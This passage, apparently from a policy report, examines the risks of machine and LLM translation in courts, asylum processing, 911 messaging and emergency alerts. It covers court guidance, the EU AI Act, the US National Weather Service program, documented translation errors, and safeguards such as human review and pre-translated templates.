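Interpreters are scarce, and waiting for one also causes harm. Austin (2026) reports in *Court Interpreter Shortages Leave Defendants Waiting for Justice* that Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago and has about five million residents, has fewer than 30 full-time court interpreters. Carlos could not communicate with immigration officials for months. *Machine Translation at the Border* reports that the US government has promised human translators to asylum seekers with limited English but doesn't always provide them.

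The journalist Andrew Deck told PBS that the United States had a backlog of 1.6 million asylum applications at the end of 2022. He said that people presented machine translation as a way to speed up processing, but that his reporting also pointed to cost-cutting as a motive.

The argument for police use of machine translation is strongest when time is short. *Innovations in natural language processing*, an article in a British police science magazine, gives abductions and hostage situations as examples. A rough translation could help officers find someone, and an interpreter could check it before anybody used it in court.

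The superior court in Orange County, California, offers a model for using machine translation on documents. The National Center for State Courts' *Navigating AI in court translation* describes how the court adapted Microsoft's Azure translator for court use in Spanish and Vietnamese, then hired certified translators and interpreters to check the output and track errors. The court reports lower costs and faster translations, and the State Justice Institute, which funds improvements in state courts, says accuracy also improved, but neither gives figures.

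The human check seems particularly important for Vietnamese, which Azure translated much less safely than Spanish in the Seattle hospital study. The court has trained its system on legal terms, so the system's error rates may be quite different from those in the study.

### Court guidance and certification

Spulak's guidance for US state courts covers both LLMs and dedicated systems. It sorts uses roughly by risk:

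- **Courtroom interactions:** never use machine translation.
- **Long conversations, or any about legal rights:** use a qualified interpreter or bilingual staff.
- **Simple directions, referrals and a first idea of what someone needs:** machine translation may be acceptable.
- **Drafts of forms, instructions and transcripts:** machine translation is acceptable if a professional legal translator reviews the result.

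Even a mistake in directions might matter if it sends someone to the wrong courtroom rather than the wrong bathroom. Spulak also warns that a person given the wrong hearing date could lose the case by default or face arrest.

The guidance recommends disclaimers, informed consent and a complaints procedure. Courts should also save copies of the source and the output, because a complaint would be hard to judge without them, which was the problem in Kansas. As of 2025, only one of the 11 states that answered a survey used machine translation in any form, and it did so only for English captions, which isn't translation between languages.

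Certification rules provide another check, because they make a person responsible for the translation. Legal Reader notes that US immigration authorities require certified English translations of foreign-language documents. Under 8 CFR 103.2(b)(3), the translator must certify that the translation is complete and accurate and that they are competent to make it. Someone who can't read Pashto can't honestly sign that certification for a ChatGPT translation of a Pashto document. However, a competent translator could sign after a quick read and miss a date that ChatGPT had added.

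Courts have applied similar standards to other evidence. According to the law firm Patterson Belknap, a federal judge in New York held that Google Translate could not replace a certified translation of payment receipts, even though a law firm's lawyers in Beijing had confirmed the output. In September 2026, a judge in Florida rejected a translated text message because the translator had used AI and was also the message's sender, according to Mealey's *Magistrate Judge* (2026).

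Translating a document with an LLM can breach confidentiality even when the translation is accurate. In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, the Upper Tribunal warned that putting confidential documents into an open tool such as ChatGPT places them in the public domain. A lawyer who uses such a tool to translate an asylum seeker's statement might expose the client to the people they fled.

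### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is stricter about AI used to assess asylum and court cases than about AI used to translate. Annex III lists high-risk uses of AI, which carry duties such as risk management and human oversight. These uses include helping authorities examine asylum applications, evaluating the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations, and helping judges interpret facts and law. But Article 6 exempts a system that only does preparatory work for these assessments, unless it profiles people. Recital 53, which explains the exemption, gives the "translation of initial documents" as an example.

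This makes sense for deciding which department should handle a letter. It is much less convincing for an asylum statement, because the officer assesses the English text, and any invented date would already be in it. Recitals help courts interpret a law but aren't binding, so one could argue that an applicant's main statement is not just an "initial document".

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. The asylum category covers only systems intended for use by or on behalf of public authorities or EU bodies, so it would normally exclude an ordinary translation app that an applicant chooses for their own paperwork.

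## What is known about harm in government and emergency communication?

Most documented failures of machine translation in public communication are ordinary errors, and staff or researchers caught several of them in tests. None is a confirmed case of an LLM inventing part of an official notice. There is better evidence of danger from warnings issued only in English.

### One notice, many readers

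Suppose a county uses an LLM to translate a flood warning: "Leave the area now. The gym at Lincoln School is open as a shelter." The translation adds "until 8 p.m." A family who can't get there by then might stay home. The message carries the county's name, so the family has little reason to doubt it. Asking neighbours who read the same language wouldn't help, because they received the same message.

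An invented deadline in a notice about benefits or voting would be harder to trace. Someone who believes the date has passed might not apply or vote, and the agency would have no record of the reason.

A hallucination in a public notice reaches every reader, while one in an individual letter reaches only its recipient. Suppose an agency translates a 10-sentence notice for 100,000 readers with a system that hallucinates in 1 sentence in 3,000, the average for older LLMs in widely used languages. The notice has about a 1 in 300 chance of containing a hallucination, which all 100,000 readers would then receive. If the agency instead sent 100,000 different letters of the same length, about 333 people would receive a hallucination. The expected number of people affected is the same in both cases.

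This makes human review much more practical for notices than for letters. At two minutes a sentence, a translator could check the notice in 20 minutes, while the letters would take more than 33,000 hours. There is little excuse for skipping that check on a ballot leaflet, but 20 minutes may be too long to delay a tornado warning.

### How agencies use machine translation

For *Investigating the Role of AI in Emergency Management* (2026), Foubert, Park and colleagues interviewed 32 emergency management professionals in different regions of the US and identified 136 uses of AI that they had adopted or could imagine. The interviewees had too few staff and shrinking budgets, and commercial products were expensive and typically did only one narrow job. A free, general tool such as Google Translate would be attractive to them. In workshops described by StateScoop, public information was among the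 uses of AI that emergency managers wanted most.

Agencies often have no good way to judge these tools. Bansal and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wilson, which found that some emergency managers had tested a tool such as Google Translate in the one language a colleague spoke, then used the result to judge it for every language. This is a poor test because the same service can be usable in one language and nearly useless in another.

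Public discussion also reveals little about harm. *LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) cites research by Vieira and colleagues, who found that press coverage of machine translation is mostly very favorable and rarely examines its limits. Coverage also tends to compare the software with no help at all, although the legal standard in the United States is often a qualified interpreter.

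The US National Weather Service (NWS) has the best-documented government program. *From Binary to Bilingual* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2025) describes how the agency developed a translation system with the company LILT. The system is a hybrid that uses LLMs to adapt a neural translation model to weather vocabulary.

The NWS first tried the system at its office in San Juan, Puerto Rico, where forecasters had translated warnings by hand for decades:

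1. The NWS trained the model on English and Spanish versions of forecasts from the 2017–2020 hurricane seasons.
2. The model drafted a translation of each new forecast, and a bilingual forecaster corrected it.
3. The software stored the corrected sentences and reused them whenever exactly the same English sentence came up again.
4. Forecasters had an hour to review the finished text before the system sent it out.

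The time to translate a public advisory on a tropical cyclone fell from 45–60 minutes to 10–15 minutes in 2022 and 5–7 minutes in 2023. LILT's own accuracy score, which compares the model's suggestions with the forecasters' edits, reached 99%. The authors include National Weather Service and LILT staff, who had an interest in a good result, but the time savings are plausible because many forecast sentences repeat.

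These results are for Spanish, with experts correcting the output. The program also aims to fully automate translation for offices without bilingual staff, where an invented sentence would be much more likely to be issued. GAO's *Weather Safety* (2026), a review by Congress's audit agency, found that the NWS had not set measurable performance goals for the project. It recommended that the NWS set them, and the NWS agreed.

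### Failures on air and in tests

In February 2025, Japan's public broadcaster, NHK, withdrew an AI translation service that added subtitles in nine languages to live English-language broadcasts. During a report on China's reaction to a US-Japan summit, an employee noticed that the Chinese subtitles called the Senkaku Islands the "Diaoyu Islands", the Chinese name for the islands, which Japan and China both claim. One subtitle read "Japan controls the Diaoyu Islands," according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

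The subtitles came from Google's translation service, which probably used an NMT system rather than an LLM. "Diaoyu" is what people in mainland China normally call the islands, so the name was not a hallucination and arguably not even a translation error. It was a problem because a Japanese public broadcaster appeared to be using China's name for disputed territory. A check for invented content would have missed this, but a short list of approved place names might have prevented it.

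According to another report in the AI Incident Database, the service already carried notices saying that the translation was automatic and might be incomplete. NHK evidently did not think the notices made the mistake acceptable. It ended the service in all nine languages, so viewers who relied on the other eight lost their subtitles too.

A more dangerous error occurred when Swiss emergency officials tested automatic translation. Fordham reports in *Beyond barriers* that the software mistranslated evacuation advice so that it directed people towards the danger. She doesn't name the system or give the wording, so her account doesn't show whether an LLM was responsible or whether the direction was invented. Nobody followed the advice, because it was only a test.

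In *Generative AI translations in high-stakes emergency messaging*, Ayvazyan, Hao and Pym (2026) had ChatGPT-4o translate earthquake instructions from an Australian state government's website into Chinese and Spanish. About 120 language and translation students, all native speakers, read the translations without seeing the English and answered questions about what to do. The table shows the share who understood each instruction.

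| English instruction | Chinese readers | Spanish readers |
|---|---|---|
| Do not use a doorway (to shelter in) | 66% | 44% |
| Cover | 94% | Not asked |
| Hold on | Not asked | 79% |
| Proceed cautiously (after stopping the car) | Not asked | 25% |
| Keep a simple list of what to do | 46% | Not asked |

The doorway instruction is the most worrying. The Spanish used *puerta*, which normally means the door itself, and many readers thought they should not open a door or walk through one. They might then stay in a room they ought to leave. The misreading of "proceed cautiously" was more common but much safer, because those readers would have stayed parked.

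The Chinese word for "drop" also covered two positions, one of which the researchers considered dangerous in an earthquake. About half of the responses included that position.

These percentages are not typical of ChatGPT's output because the researchers picked passages that looked wrong and shortened the text around them. "Do not use a doorway" is vague in English too, so a human translation might have confused some readers.

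All of these are ordinary errors, because each traces back to a word in the source. However, the Chinese version of "Drop, cover and hold on" ends with "until the shaking stops", which isn't in the English sentence that the researchers quote. They don't discuss the phrase, and it may come from elsewhere in the text. It is standard earthquake advice, so if it had any effect, it would probably help readers.

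Ayvazyan and colleagues then asked ChatGPT to list the features of the best warning texts in each language and to revise its translations accordingly. The revised translations were considerably easier to understand and act on. The researchers still recommend human revision, partly because someone has to take responsibility for errors and delays.

*ITALERT* (Staiano, Han and colleagues, 2025) found similar problems in Italian emergency texts, where GPT-4o and Google's system both had trouble with tone, ambiguity and specialist terms.

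As in healthcare, the lack of confirmed fabrications is only weak evidence that they don't occur. Even a reader who spots an invented sentence may be unable to report it, because the agency may not take complaints in their language.

### Messages coming in

A mistranslated message from a member of the public to an agency affects one case instead of thousands, but it can delay help or send it to the wrong place. Nobody can check such a message in advance, though the recipient can ask questions, which the reader of a leaflet usually can't.

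Court and colleagues visited a 911 center in Ohio that had begun translating emergency text messages automatically. The vendor advertised support for 55 languages and said it used Microsoft Azure. The researchers describe the product as LLM-based but could not determine exactly how it worked. The center's staff had received no data on its accuracy, and no human translator checked its output, even afterwards.

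Two native speakers tried the system, and both had problems. It was designed to handle only Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages. It recognized Nepali only in the Devanagari script, while most local Nepali speakers text in the Latin alphabet. One tester wasn't sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard. The trial was informal, and the researchers don't report any invented content, but it shows that a system can support Nepali and still be of little use to local Nepali speakers.

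The dispatcher saw both the original message and the translation, but the person in danger was not shown the translation or the detected language, or told that a machine was translating. Court and colleagues recommend showing the translation to both people. The sender often knows some English, while the dispatcher usually knows nothing of the other language, so the sender is more likely to notice that "my brother" has become "my father".

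The text service could also draw people away from voice calls, for which the center already provided human interpreters. Staff prefer calls because they can hear background noise and distress. But one local news report said that people could now text "instead of relying on language interpreters".

Some of the English translations in Bansal and colleagues' crisis test would be dangerous in an emergency call. Gemini translated a patient's worry about chest pain from Nigerian Fulfulde as "My heart is aching and I am very troubled," which a dispatcher could easily mistake for grief. In a translation from Kanuri, a report that Turkey had seized ventilators destined for Spain became one that Turkey was sending Spain a ventilator. A similar reversal in a message about supplies could lead an aid agency to skip a town that had none.

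Neither example is clearly a hallucination, since both keep the subject of the source. In the same test, however, GPT-5.4-mini turned a Dinka sentence about screening patients with fever into a statement that people are "lazy, foolish, and full of anger and hatred". A dispatcher who received that translation might suspect abuse or a prank.

Using software to decide which messages are urgent adds a further risk. Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, wrote 100 disaster scenarios with ChatGPT's help and translated them into 29 languages with NLLB-200. They had Llama 3.2, a small LLM, rate the urgency of each version. It rated a major gas leak in a residential area "Critical" in English, "Medium" in Chinese, "Low" in Marathi and "Not Urgent" in Amharic. Human raters working in four languages were much more consistent.

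In the researchers' own example, the Chinese, Marathi and Amharic versions all still contain a word meaning "immediately" or "urgently", so the rating model seems to have been at fault there, although the researchers attribute the changes largely to translation quality. Llama 3.2 officially supports only eight languages, and a larger model would probably do better. The result is a good reason not to let a small, cheap model sort emergency messages, but it is weak evidence about translation itself.

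### US policy since March 2025

On March 1, 2025, Executive Order 14224 made English the official language of the United States. The administration also revoked a requirement that federal agencies assist people with limited English, according to The Daily Climate's *U.S. pauses weather alerts translation*, which summarizes a Washington Post report. The Justice Department's later guidance left the Civil Rights Act of 1964 in place, as NILC points out.

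On April 9, 2025, the NWS stopped its automatic translations. Ayvazyan and colleagues suggest this might have been a practical result of the order, but the agency told them the cause was a lapsed contract. The translations later resumed, and by December 2025, according to GAO, the National Hurricane Center and about a quarter of NWS forecast offices were taking part in the project, which covered Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Samoan.

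Federal policy has therefore weakened the general duty to help people with limited English while expanding some specific language services. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) will require mobile phone companies to support standard emergency alerts in English and 14 other languages from 2028. The Section 1557 rule on human review covers health programs, so it would not apply to a county's evacuation order or a notice about voting.

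Some local rules are stronger. Boston must translate public information into every language spoken by at least 1,000 residents or 5% of residents, whichever is fewer, according to Fordham. Washington State has a similar threshold for emergency messages. It requires officials in King County, which includes Seattle, to communicate in almost 30 languages, while several rural counties need only Spanish, according to NWPB's *Wildfire Lessons Teach Counties How To Communicate With Spanish Speakers*.

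In October 2024, the Australian state of Victoria offered general emergency information in 40 languages, while people in Melbourne, its capital, speak more than 270 at home. The state had no official translation of the earthquake instructions that Ayvazyan and colleagues tested. *Translating Under Pressure* (2026) proposes turning Italian Civil Protection messages into simplified English, as a shared second language for residents and visitors, when full translation isn't feasible. This requires only one well-resourced language pair, but it doesn't help people who know neither Italian nor English.

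### Who benefits and who bears the errors?

The argument for machine translation is that the usual alternative is no translation. NWPB's *How Do You Say ‘Evacuate’ In Tagalog?* (2018) reports that during the wildfires of 2014 and 2015, some farm workers in central Washington did not understand the evacuation notices they received and narrowly escaped. Those fires led to the state's translation law. When the Marshall Fire spread through Boulder County, Colorado, in December 2021, many residents received no alert, and those who did received it only in English, according to CU Boulder's *Project aims to improve multilingual emergency alerting in Colorado* (2026).

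GAO found that state and local authorities sent most of their mobile phone alerts only in English between December 2019 and December 2024, while the NWS sends all of its own in English and Spanish. The local alerts may be the ones that contain an evacuation order. Machine translation could help, and Robinson (2025), who examined translation for communities threatened by tropical cyclones, calls commercial systems promising.

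The argument against automatic translation is that the people with the least access to a corrected version are also the most likely to receive an invented one. Agencies tend to pay for human translation in the largest languages, which machines also translate best. A community too small to meet Boston's threshold may have to rely on automatic translation, probably in a language with little training text. An average error rate for a city's whole website would hide the higher risk in smaller languages, because most visitors would be reading Spanish or Chinese.

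As with patient letters, an unreviewed translation of an urgent warning is probably better than English alone for readers of Spanish, as long as someone corrects it soon afterwards, but not for readers of Dinka. A translation that sends people the wrong way is worse than an English warning they know they can't read, because they can ask a neighbour what it says.

### Templates and approved languages

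Most emergencies are unexpected, but the messages about them are not. An agency can therefore have people translate standard messages in advance and leave blanks for the details:

"Flash flood warning for [place] until [time]. Move to higher ground now."

When a flood comes, an official picks a pre-translated template and fills in the place and time. The software inserts these details into every translation without generating new text, so it can't hallucinate. Translators check the translations months earlier, so review doesn't delay the warning.

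New York City has more than 2,000 professionally translated templates and sends warnings in 12 languages, as well as sign language. Officials told Fordham that they had to simplify the English before sending it to translators. Santa Barbara County, California, assembles messages from translated pieces in a spreadsheet and asks local organizations to check the wording. It also records audio for Indigenous languages that have no written form, which text translation systems could not serve.

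The FCC's new phone alerts will also use templates. The FCC's order, published in December (Federal Register, 2025), adopts separate templates for tornado and flash flood warnings and for the most extreme emergencies of each kind, because the two levels convey different degrees of urgency.

These cities have found templates workable, and the Puerto Rico project shows that reusing approved sentences saves a great deal of time, but neither measured how many errors templates prevent. Human translations also need maintenance. When LILT checked about 44,000 sentences translated by the San Juan office, it removed more than 9,000 problems, such as inconsistent phrasing and outdated terms. The office's word for a thunderstorm, *tronada*, was unfamiliar to Cubans and Mexicans, so the national version uses *tormenta eléctrica*.

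Templates also can't cover everything. If a bridge collapses on the evacuation route, an official has to write a new sentence, and somebody or something has to translate it. Here an agency needs to have decided in advance which languages it trusts a machine to handle. A useful list would record:

- the system and the date of the last test
- the direction, since a system may be fit for reading messages but not for sending them
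- the variety and script, such as Nepali in the Latin alphabet
- who reviews the output, and whether it can go out before they have finished

The support for such lists is indirect and comes from the large differences between languages and how quickly commercial systems change. Ayvazyan and colleagues describe an earlier study in which two potentially fatal errors in AI translations of emergency messages had disappeared from the same systems' output three months later. Quality can also fall without notice, so approvals need an expiry date.
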